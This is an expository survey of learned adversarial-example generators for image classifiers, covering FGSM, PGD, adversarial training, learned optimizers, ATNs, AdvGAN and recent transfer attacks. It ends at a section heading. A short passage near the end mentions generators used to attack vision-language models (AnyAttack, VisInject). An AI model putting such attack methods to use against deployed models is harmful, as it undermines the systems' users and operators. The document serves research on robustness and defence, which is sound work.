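# Learned generators of adversarial examples: from convolutional networks to recurrent optimizers

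## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and learned optimizers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the usual case, changing each pixel by a few brightness levels can turn a correct label into a wrong one, even though a person would hardly notice the change. Most attacks search for such a change with a short hand-written procedure that follows the gradient of the classifier's error. A learned generator instead uses a second neural network, trained to output the change either all at once or in a series of steps.

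Interest in learned generators came largely from adversarial training, a defence that trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against its current weights. The search for these examples has to run repeatedly for every training image as the classifier changes. A faster search would reduce the computation this defence needs, and a stronger one might make the defence more effective. From 2017 on, researchers tried convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images, as generators. Around 2020 they turned to small recurrent networks, which work step by step and keep a memory between steps. Judging either kind requires knowing the hand-written methods they compete with. The recurrent kind also draws on earlier research into learned optimizers that was unrelated to attacks.

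### The min-max objective

Let x be an image, y its true label and θ the classifier's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) grows as the classifier's output for x moves away from y. Ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for a perturbation δ of the image that raises the loss.

The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel may change, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified such a limit by the precision of the image file. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to a smaller change. The budgets in common use are larger. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, usually allow 8/255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual budget is 0.3. Changes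 of that size are easily visible, but the digits stay readable because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and labels, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The max, called the inner maximization, is the attack. The min trains the classifier on what the attack finds. If the value of the whole expression is small, no allowed perturbation does much damage. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a deep network in the time that training allows, so every practical method trains on the result of a search that stops early.

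Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, gives some theoretical support for alternating between the two problems. It implies that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to update θ and lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the theorem's conditions do not hold in their case, because their networks' activation functions have kinks and their maximizers are only approximate. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in their runs.

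Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changed the objective. Their method, TRADES, separates the demand for a correct answer from the demand for a stable one:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the classifier's output. The first term concerns the clean image only. The second penalizes any perturbed image x′ whose output strays from the clean output, whatever the label, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. An inner maximization is still there, with one quirk: at x′ = x the second term has its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the search must begin from a slightly noisy copy of the image. With 1/λ = 6, a CIFAR-10 network classified 84.92% of clean test images correctly and 56.61% under a twenty-step attack. With 1/λ = 1 the figures were 88.64% and 49.14%,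 and a network trained on the plain min-max objective reached 87.30% and 47.04%. Zhang and colleagues also expected that a more exhaustive inner search would give a better defence, and much of the case for learned attacks in training rests on that expectation.

### One step: FGSM

The cheapest approximate answer to the inner maximization comes from pretending that the loss is linear near x. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which backpropagation delivers in one forward and one backward pass through the network. For small δ,

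L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The budget restricts each pixel separately, so the sum falls apart into one tiny problem per pixel. Where gᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is −ε. Hence

δ = ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It raises the linear estimate by ε · Σ|gᵢ|, so small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at ε = 8/255 the estimated gain is about 96 times the average |gᵢ|. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too linearly in a space with too many dimensions.

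The method is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on images perturbed with ε = 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits at the same ε. They then trained a similar network on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, regenerating the FGSM images as the weights changed, and its error on FGSM images dropped to 17.9%. This figure measures resistance only to the one-step attack used to make the training images, so it doesn't show that the defence works against other attacks.

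One of FGSM's two weaknesses is that it ignores curvature. It jumps straight to a corner of the allowed box using only the slope at the centre. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) used the piecewise linear structure of many networks to measure how linear they are between those points. It reports significantly more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones, and concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples is false. FGSM's one-step estimate is therefore less reliable in the direction it takes than in a random one. This may not matter much with small perturbation budgets, where Mądry and colleagues found the loss often linear enough for FGSM to land near the result of a longer search.

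Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found the other weakness when they tried adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and regular that a network can learn to recognize it and infer the label from it. They called this effect label leaking. It disappeared when they made the training images without the true label, by taking one step toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. The network then scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. A many-step version of that attack at 16/255 still reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network without adversarial training.

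Hiding the true labels from the attacker may not prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes leaking in a network whose attacker never saw them. The paper suggests that after one-step training, the gradients at a clean image and at its perturbed copy can point in slightly opposed directions, so that a step along the clean image's gradient lowers the loss. If so, the problem is one-step training itself. Mądry and colleagues saw the consequence at larger perturbation budgets, where FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to a multi-step attack. A sudden form of this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, later became a research topic.

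### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the same kind of step repeatedly, on a smaller scale, and measures the gradient afresh each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. For this kind of limit, the projection Π clips each pixel to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, where x is the original image. The attack increases the loss, but it is called descent because it descends on the negative loss. One step of size ε from the clean image is the same as FGSM.

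Kurakin and colleagues had trained on a version of this attack that starts at the clean image, but saw no benefit. They suspected that their ImageNet models were too small. Mądry and colleagues made the training work on smaller images, using wide networks and a random starting point inside the box. They took 40 steps of 0.01 with a perturbation budget of 0.3 for MNIST, and seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. In both settings the steps add up to more than the budget, so an attack that starts in the middle of the box can reach the edge and still have steps left to change direction.

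Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around a single image. The runs ended at many different places, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack limited to gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does. If they are right, a replacement for PGD that also relies only on gradients could not raise the loss much further.

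### A toy problem

A one-pixel example shows the separate effects of step count and step size. The loss is L(d) = d − 3d², with d between −0.3 and 0.3, and the attack starts from d = 0. The slope is 1 − 6d, so the loss rises to a maximum of 0.0833 at d = 1/6 and then falls.

At d = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to 0.3, where the loss is 0.03 because the jump goes far past the maximum. PGD with α = 0.1 moves to 0.1 and then to 0.2, where the slope is negative, so it steps back to 0.1 and keeps alternating between the two. After ten steps it is at 0.2 with a loss of 0.08. This is close to the maximum, but it never gets there however many steps it takes.

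| Search | Final d | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Four steps of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 | 0.1625 | 0.0833 |
| True maximum | 0.1667 | 0.0833 |

With steps of 0.01, the search is still climbing after ten steps. With steps of 0.3, it alternates between 0.3 and 0 and ends where it began, so ten steps can be worse than one. Halving the step each time brings the search very close to the maximum in four steps. A rule that used the size of the slope as well as its sign could do better still, since moving by one sixth of the slope reaches the maximum, at 1/6, in one step. But the factor of one sixth comes from the curvature of this particular loss, which a real attacker does not know beforehand. A network trained on many losses of the same family might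 learn a similar scaling.

### Cost, and how to test a defence

Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass, and the passes must run in sequence because each gradient depends on the previous step. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models the time for one pass over the training set as a fixed amount plus a constant amount for each PGD step. This gives 13.4 seconds with three steps and about 110 seconds with forty, the conventional number on MNIST.

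FGSM and PGD nevertheless remain in use. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes them as the approximations in use, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on efficient adversarial training, uses PGD with ten steps of 2/255 or two steps of 4/255.

The same searches also serve as tests. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack. In a white-box attack the attacker uses the target's own gradients. In a transfer attack the attacker makes the examples on a substitute model and then tries them on the target. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much depends on the choice:

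| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

One and the same network looks 46% robust or 86% robust. A failed attack proves only that this attack failed, so any such figure is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak test flatters the defence. (Hence the later move to AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.)

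A stronger white-box attack does not always transfer better. Kurakin and colleagues took examples that fooled one ImageNet network and tried them on a second network with the same design but a different random initialization. Of the FGSM examples, 56% also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for the many-step version of FGSM and only 13% for the many-step attack toward the least likely class, which was the most effective of the three against the first network. They thought the many-step attacks might be overfitting to the details of the first network.

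### Optimizers that learn their update rule

PGD treats every gradient alike: take the sign, multiply by α, clip. Nothing in the rule depends on earlier gradients or on the kind of loss at hand. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced such hand-written rules with a trained network. They had the training of neural networks in mind, where the goal is to lower a loss, but the set-up works for climbing too with a change of sign. If z stands for the numbers to optimize and f for the loss, the update is

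zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + uₜ, where (uₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(∇f(zₜ), hₜ; φ)

The network m, with parameters φ, is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state is kept. At each iteration, it takes the current gradient and its hidden state hₜ as input, and outputs a step uₜ and a new hidden state. The hidden state lets each step depend on past gradients. Momentum also uses past gradients, but it follows a fixed, hand-written rule of continuing in the average recent direction, whereas an LSTM can learn its own rule.

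A single recurrent network that handled tens of thousands of numbers together would need a huge hidden state and far too many parameters. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore made the optimizer coordinate-wise, running the same small LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, separately on every coordinate. All copies share the parameters φ, but each has its own hidden state, so two coordinates with different gradient histories can move differently. The optimizer stays the same size for ten coordinates or fifty thousand. The drawback is that each coordinate's update uses no information about the other coordinates beyond what its own gradient contains.

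The optimizer is trained by unrolling, which means writing out a stretch of its steps as a single long computation, adding up the losses f(zₜ) along the way, and backpropagating through the whole chain to find how φ should change. Counting every loss, not just the last, gives the optimizer a training signal at each step. Andrychowicz and colleagues treated the gradients fed into m as if they did not depend on φ, which avoided computing second derivatives. Their runs on quadratic functions and on a small MNIST classifier lasted 100 steps, unrolled 20 at a time.

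On the problems it was trained for, the LSTM beat four standard optimizers, each with a tuned learning rate. On the MNIST classifier, it kept its lead over 200 steps, and also when the classifier had twice as many hidden units or a second layer. It failed when the classifier used ReLU activations instead of sigmoid. A learned update rule can fail when the shape of the loss changes, and it is hard to predict which changes will make it fail.

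The experiment closest to an adversarial attack was style transfer, in which the optimizer adjusts the pixels of a picture to combine the content of one image with the style of another. The optimizer trained on 64 × 64 images with a single style, but it also performed very well at 128 × 128 with an unfamiliar style.

### Two troubles with unrolling

Longer unrolls run into exploding gradients. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) analyzed the simplest case, where only the learning rate η of plain gradient descent is learned. The derivative of the final loss with respect to η contains a product with one factor (I − ηH) for nearly every step of the run, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives at that step. If the factors stretch some direction by more than 1, the product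 grows exponentially. Ten factors of 1.1 multiply to 2.6, and a thousand multiply to about 10⁴¹. In practice, the outcome of training can become extremely sensitive to the learning rate. When Metz and colleagues trained a small network for 40 steps, varying only the learning rate between 0.1469 and 0.1484, the runs produced drastically different networks.

Shorter unrolls avoid the explosion but introduce a bias. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) traces this bias to noise. In ordinary training, each gradient comes from a random batch of data, so the weights jitter, mostly in directions where the loss curves steeply. Cutting the learning rate reduces the jitter and lowers the loss immediately, but it also stops the slow progress along gently curved directions, which lowers the loss only much later. A short unroll captures the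 immediate drop in loss but ends before the lost progress matters. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the learned learning rates were too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

These problems held back general-purpose learned optimizers for years. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute the limited use of such optimizers to poor generalization and the compute needed to train them. VeLO, the most ambitious, took 4,000 TPU-months to train and still did not generalize to models above 600 million parameters. Their own optimizer took 4.5 GPU-hours to train and stayed stable on a language model of 1.3 billion parameters. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) extended the training to longer runs and beat well-tuned AdamW, a standard hand-written optimizer, on all their tasks. Both groups train by perturbing φ at random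 and comparing the results, instead of backpropagating through long unrolls. Both optimizers also work without recurrence. They are plain feed-forward networks whose inputs include running averages of past gradients, so these hand-chosen statistics serve as the memory instead of a hidden state.

### Why the inner maximization looks like a good fit

Attacking an image is an easier task for a learned optimizer than training a large model. Xiong and Hsieh (2020) made this case most directly in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*. At any moment in adversarial training, all the inner problems share the same loss function and network weights and differ only in the image and its label, so the optimizer has to do well only on this narrow family of problems. Training examples are also plentiful because, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning to Defense by Learning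 to Attack*, every pairing of an image with a state of the classifier is a new problem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a hundred passes over them produce five million problems.

The problems are also short, often about ten steps, which makes exploding gradients and short-horizon bias much less serious. A product of only ten factors is unlikely to explode. Short-horizon bias arises when an optimizer is trained on short runs and then used on longer ones, so an attack that is both trained and run for ten steps avoids it. Gradient noise is mostly absent as well, because the gradient for a fixed image and fixed weights is normally exact. Wu and colleagues showed that on quadratic losses without noise, choosing the best learning rate and momentum for the next step is also best in the long run. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the same for attacks, because the loss around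 an image is not quadratic.

However, the classifier changes after every batch, and the ReLU failure suggests that a learned rule may fail on an unfamiliar loss, so the optimizer has to keep learning alongside the classifier. A learned rule that reads gradients also needs a forward and a backward pass for each step, which account for most of PGD's computation, and it adds computation of its own. It can save time only by taking fewer steps. If PGD's end points are about as good as gradients can find, there is also little room for a learned rule to produce stronger attacks.

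## Networks that turn an image into a perturbation (2017–2018)

In 2017 several groups tried to avoid PGD's repeated passes through the classifier at attack time by training an attack generator in advance. This second network takes an image and outputs a perturbation in a single forward pass.

Training the generator still requires the classifier. For each training image, the generator outputs a perturbation, the classifier processes the perturbed image, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier into the generator's weights. PGD uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the pixels of one image, whereas generator training uses it to adjust weights that are used for every image.

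Training a generator saves computation only if the attacker wants to perturb enough images. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained each of their ImageNet generators for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images. This required 128,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier, as many as ten-step PGD would use on 12,800 images. Beyond that number, the generator uses less computation than PGD, provided its forward pass takes no more computation than a few passes through the classifier. The calculation assumes that the classifier stays the same throughout, as it did in the first experiments.

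### Adversarial Transformation Networks

An Adversarial Transformation Network, or ATN, receives an image x and outputs an altered image g(x), which the classifier f should assign to a chosen class t. Each target class needs its own ATN. Baluja and Fischer trained it to minimize

β · d(g(x), x) + d(f(g(x)), r(f(x), t))

where d is the L2 loss, based on squared differences. The first term penalizes changes to the image. The second compares the classifier's output for the altered image with a desired output r, which the attacker builds from the output for the clean image by raising the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability and rescaling everything to add up to 1. If a classifier gives a digit 90% for "3" and 10% for "8", and the target is "7", the desired output is about 57% for "7", 38% for "3" and 4% for "8". The other classes keep their order, which should allow a smaller change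 to the image than demanding a certain "7" would. The true label appears nowhere, so unlabelled images are enough for training.

This loss has no perturbation budget. The weight β scales the penalty for changing the image, and a tanh function at the output keeps pixels in the valid range, but there is no fixed limit on how much a single pixel can change within that range. On MNIST, the most successful of three designs, a small fully connected network, made the classifier assign the target class to 69.1% of images at β = 0.01, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001. The digits resembled the originals less as β fell. Because the perturbation size is not bounded, these rates are not comparable with FGSM's at a fixed ε.

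On ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, then a leading classifier. They trained 20 ATNs, five designs for each of four target classes. Twelve redrew the whole image and succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of test images. The other eight only added a perturbation to the original. Six of these succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% of images, and the two with "volcano" as the target class succeeded on 0.2% and 0.0%.

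The networks that added a perturbation mostly ignored their input, and each learned roughly one pattern that it added to every image. One network, trained to make a classifier label images "soccer ball", drew part of a ball in the lower left corner. A single pattern that works on most images is evidently easier to learn than a separate pattern for each image, and the loss allows it.

Baluja and Fischer also gave the MNIST generators the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer for the clean image. The success rate hardly changed. For the fully connected design at β = 0.005, it was 81.4% with the activations and 84.1% without them. This is not surprising, because a fixed classifier's activations depend only on the image, which the generator already receives.

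### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network. Their system, AdvGAN, builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator G reads the clean image and outputs a perturbation G(x). The sum x + G(x) goes both to the classifier under attack and to a discriminator D, an image network that outputs how real the picture looks. The generator and discriminator have designs borrowed from image-to-image translation, where a convolutional network turns, say, a sketch into a photograph. The full loss is

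L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

with

L_adv = E[ ℓ(x + G(x), t) ]

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ]

The generator minimizes L while the discriminator maximizes it. In L_adv, ℓ measures how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score, and it is zero once the target class has the highest score. L_GAN falls when the discriminator classifies perturbed images as real. The experiments used a least-squares version instead of the logarithms because it trained more stably. L_hinge penalizes a perturbation only when its total length exceeds c.

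A limit on a perturbation's total length still allows large changes to individual pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a length of 8.4, but so does turning about 70 pixels from black to white and leaving the rest unchanged. Xiao and colleagues tested under per-pixel limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which the hinge can't guarantee without a further step such as clipping.

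Under these limits, Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN made three MNIST classifiers assign 97.1% to 98.3% of images to the target class. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 94.7% of images against a 32-layer ResNet and 99.3% against a Wide ResNet. None of these classifiers had been trained to resist attacks. Removing the discriminator lowered the MNIST figure from 98.3% to 91.1%, and a simpler loss resembling Baluja and Fischer's gave 86.2%. So the discriminator seems to improve the attack's success rate as well as the images' appearance.

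The trained generator made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an optimization attack. These figures exclude the time spent training the generator. Xiao and colleagues call the setting "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the classifier's weights to train the generator but doesn't need the classifier afterwards.

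The most interesting AdvGAN result concerns the public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was adversarially trained with PGD. The network kept 93.66% accuracy under PGD but only 88.93% under AdvGAN. A generator can therefore find adversarial examples that a PGD run misses, at least on one network whose weights stay fixed while the generator trains. This is slightly at odds with the conjecture that gradient attacks can't do much better than PGD, although more PGD steps or random starts might have narrowed the gap.

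### Training the generator and the classifier together

If a generator is so cheap to run, it could supply the examples for adversarial training. But then the classifier changes with every batch, and the generator has to keep learning too. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, alternated the two, one update for the generator and one for the classifier. Their generator doesn't look at the picture at all. Its input is Δ, the gradient of the true class's probability with respect to the pixels, and eight convolutional layers turn that into a perturbation. The generator minimizes

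F(x + G(Δ))_y + c · ‖G(Δ)‖²

where F(·)_y is the probability that the classifier gives the true class. Again there is only a price on size and no hard limit. If c is too low, the generator learns huge perturbations, and if it is too high, it learns to output nothing. The classifier then trains on the clean image and the perturbed image with equal weight.

On CIFAR-10, training with the generator raised accuracy on clean test images from 77.48% to 80.33%, compared with 78.12% for FGSM training. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 44.32% to 50.44%. Lee and colleagues deliberately used a small classifier, which leaves more room for improvement. They also report better robustness than with FGSM training, but they measured it only with one-step gradient attacks, which many weak defences withstand. Training took three to four times as long as with FGSM, because the system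 runs FGSM's forward and backward pass to get the gradient and then runs the generator as well.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, trained an attack network called AttNet, which takes an image and its true label as input, but not the gradient. It has three fully connected layers of 300 units each. They set a hard limit η on the change to any pixel. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so η = 0.3 on MNIST corresponds to a limit of 0.15 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

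They treated attack and defence as a game in which the classifier moves first and the attacker replies. If θ stands for the classifier's weights, v for AttNet's, and f(θ, v) for the average loss on perturbed images, the goal is the θ that minimizes the maximum of f over v. Simple alternation updates θ as if v were going to stay put. Hamm and Mehra instead had the classifier minimize

f(θ, v) + (γ/2) · ‖∂f/∂v‖²

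The second term is large when a small change to AttNet's weights would raise the loss a lot. Penalizing it steers the classifier away from weights at which the attacker's next update would sharply increase the loss. The penalty follows from differentiating the loss through one anticipated update of v.

The table gives test error in percent under FGSM, then under an AttNet trained against the classifier in that row. A higher error means a stronger attack.

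| Classifier | MNIST, η = 0.2 | MNIST, η = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, η = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, η = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3 / 99.9 | 98.5 / 100 | 76.6 / 50.4 | 82.3 / 68.5 |
| Many rounds of FGSM training | 13.1 / 100 | 68.8 / 100 | 58.8 / 45.4 | 33.8 / 79.7 |
| Penalized training against FGSM | 8.5 / 95.6 | 22.1 / 100 | 48.1 / 34.3 | 46.2 / 60.7 |
| Alternating training against AttNet | 9.6 / 1.6 | 33.4 / 89.7 | 72.1 / 23.8 | 77.1 / 25.8 |
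| Penalized training against AttNet | 10.9 / 1.0 | 7.9 / 36.4 | 73.1 / 23.9 | 77.5 / 26.6 |

For the two classifiers trained against FGSM, each MNIST figure is the highest error on FGSM images from any round, including images made against earlier classifiers.

On MNIST, AttNet looks much stronger than FGSM. Even at the smallest limit, η = 0.1, it caused 69.7% error on the undefended classifier, compared with 44.6% for FGSM. It was also highly effective against classifiers hardened with FGSM. This is weak evidence of its strength, however, because a classifier trained on FGSM images may resist FGSM and little else, as Mądry and colleagues had found. Hamm and Mehra's tables include no multi-step attack, so they don't show whether AttNet would have beaten PGD.

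On CIFAR-10, FGSM beat AttNet against the undefended classifier at both limits. The two classifiers trained against AttNet were nearly immune to it, with 24% to 27% error, compared with the undefended network's 22% on clean images. But this training barely helped against FGSM, which still caused more than 70% error on them, almost as much as on the undefended network.

AttNet's small size may explain part of this. Its last layer has only 300 inputs, so before the pixel limit applies, every perturbation it can make is a weighted sum of 300 stored patterns, plus a constant one, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. Once a classifier resists that restricted family of changes, AttNet cannot fool it, however well AttNet is trained.

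Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017) developed a similar generator at about the same time in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*. It is an autoencoder, a network that normally learns to reproduce its input, and it takes only the image as input. For defence, they left the classifier's weights unchanged and put another trained network in front of it to clean the images. They also proposed repeating attack and repair as a competition.

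### Knowledge that goes stale

The best perturbation for an image depends on the classifier's weights θ as well as on the image. PGD gets information about θ from the gradient it computes at each step. A generator whose only input is the image, or the image and its label, gets no information about θ when it runs, so any information it uses about the classifier must already be stored in its own weights.

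A generator could match FGSM exactly on a linear classifier by storing one pattern per class. In logistic regression, for example, the gradient of the loss is the weight vector multiplied by a number, and its signs are the same for every image with the same label. In a deep network the signs vary from image to image, so the generator has to store an approximation of how the classifier responds across the space of images. Seen this way, the single pattern of Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks is a simple compromise that treats the classifier as roughly linear.

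When the classifier takes a training step, PGD uses the new gradient and adapts at once, while the generator keeps producing the old perturbation. The linear approximation behind FGSM gives a rough estimate of how much this weakens the generator's attack. If all gradient components have the same size, and the signs of the old perturbation match the new gradient on a share p of the pixel values, the old perturbation achieves 2p − 1 of the increase in the classifier's loss that a new one would. That is 80% at 90% agreement, 20% at 60%, and zero at 50%.

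In adversarial training, each classifier update lowers the loss on the perturbations the generator currently makes, so the classifier changes specifically where the generator's knowledge of it used to apply.

In a side experiment, Hamm and Mehra made FGSM images against an MNIST classifier at η = 0.3 and retrained the classifier on them. The retrained classifier then misclassified only 1.5% of test digits perturbed with the old classifier's gradient, but 89.2% of the same digits perturbed with its own gradient under the same rule and size limit. A frozen generator that had learned to imitate FGSM perfectly on the old classifier would also have caused only 1.5% error.

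Learned generators also depend on the weights of the classifier they were trained against. Baluja and Fischer took an adversarial transformation network (ATN) that fooled its own MNIST classifier 82.5% of the time and tried its images on a second classifier with the same architecture but different initial weights. Success fell to 15.7%. This is an extreme case, since two separately trained networks differ far more than one network does before and after an update. Some of what an ATN learns can still transfer. Training an ATN of the same kind against three classifiers at once raised its success on two unseen ones to 34.7% and 64.1%.

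The tests of AdvGAN on defended classifiers come closer to the conditions of adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on an undefended network and then tried its examples on adversarially trained versions of that network. On their first MNIST model, the success rate dropped from 97.9% to between 5.6% and 8.0%, partly because the generator had been trained against the old network and partly because the new ones were harder to fool. FGSM images made from the undefended network succeeded even less often, at 1.6% to 4.4%.

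Continuing to train the generator could keep it effective as the classifier changes. Baluja and Fischer suggested training ATNs on a snapshot of the classifier, mixing their images into its training batches, and replacing any ATN that stops working, but they left the experiment for later. Lee and colleagues reasoned that the generator would stay near its best as long as the classifier changed slowly enough. With both approaches, the generator must be trained throughout the classifier's training, rather than only once as intended. Even one generator update per batch requires a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, the same as FGSM.

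Continued training also can't help a generator that is too small for its task. On CIFAR-10, Hamm and Mehra tested the two classifiers hardened against AttNet with new AttNets trained on the finished weights, and these still missed most of what FGSM found. A generator is therefore limited both by how much it can store about the classifier and by how quickly it can replace that information. Giving it the gradient as an input eases both limits, because it no longer has to store a description of the classifier. Jiang and colleagues later tested a generator without that input, and the classifier they trained against it had 0.01% robust accuracy.

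Staleness hardly matters when the target is fixed. An attacker who faces a finished classifier can train the generator for as long as necessary and then use it on any number of images. If the weights are hidden, the attacker can train on a substitute model, but the substitute has to be a good one. When Xiao and colleagues fitted the substitute only once, to the target's outputs on clean images, AdvGAN succeeded on only 10.3% of images against a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Success rose to 78.5% when they alternately updated the substitute and the generator, using the target's outputs on the newest adversarial images.

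### Generators in 2025 and 2026

Such generators are now used mainly for transfer attacks and are trained on the substitute model. Many recent ones no longer target the substitute's final output. LTP, a common reference method, trains its generator to increase the difference between the features a middle layer computes for the clean and perturbed images, on the assumption that different networks have more of these features in common than final decisions.

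In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) re-tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with perturbations limited to 16/255. They averaged the results over eight ordinary classifiers and five defences. The table compares the best and worst of the seven generators with four attacks that use hand-written gradient steps.

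| Attack | Kind | Average success | Success on an adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One gradient step | 30.3% | 40.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Ten gradient steps with momentum | 38.3% | 40.6% |
| GRA | Later gradient attack | 67.9% | 49.7% |
| DRA | Gradient steps on a fine-tuned substitute | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| FAP | Generator | 42.9% | 41.8% |
| LTP | Generator | 75.1% | 41.1% |

A good generator clearly beats the basic gradient attacks on average and needs only one pass per image. On the adversarially trained model, however, LTP is only about one percentage point ahead of FGSM. The strongest attack in the table uses ordinary gradient steps on a better substitute, so attacks can also be made to transfer without a learned generator. Generated attacks also transfer poorly from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. LTP fooled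 a ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and a standard vision transformer on 53.5%. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) had the best result of the seven methods on that transformer, at 56.3%. It trains the generator on features from transformers that learned without labels.

Some later generators also produce nearly the same pattern for every image. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found that LTP and a similar generator added nearly identical circular textures to all images. In the layer that LTP attacks, about 83% of the 512 channels barely reacted. Nakka and Alahi therefore trained separate generators, each to disturb a single channel, and kept the 40 that transferred best. Their best single generator, with a budget of 10/255 and an older convolutional network, VGG16, as the substitute, changed the predicted label on 84.0% of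 images, averaged over 16 convolutional classifiers, compared with 71.5% for LTP. On seven transformers, the new method reached only 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best earlier generator. If the attacker may try ten of the generators on each image and count any success, the figure for convolutional classifiers rises to 93.9%.

*GENADA* (2026) extends the approach from images to time series, using a generator that runs either once or repeatedly. It enforces the budget strictly by taking the signs of the generator's output and multiplying them by ε, as FGSM does with the gradient.

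Researchers also use trained generators to test language models that accept images. *AnyAttack* (2024) pre-trained one on large image collections for this purpose, and *VisInject* (2026) reused the generator's public weights without retraining.

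## A convolutional attacker that reads the gradient: Jiang and colleagues

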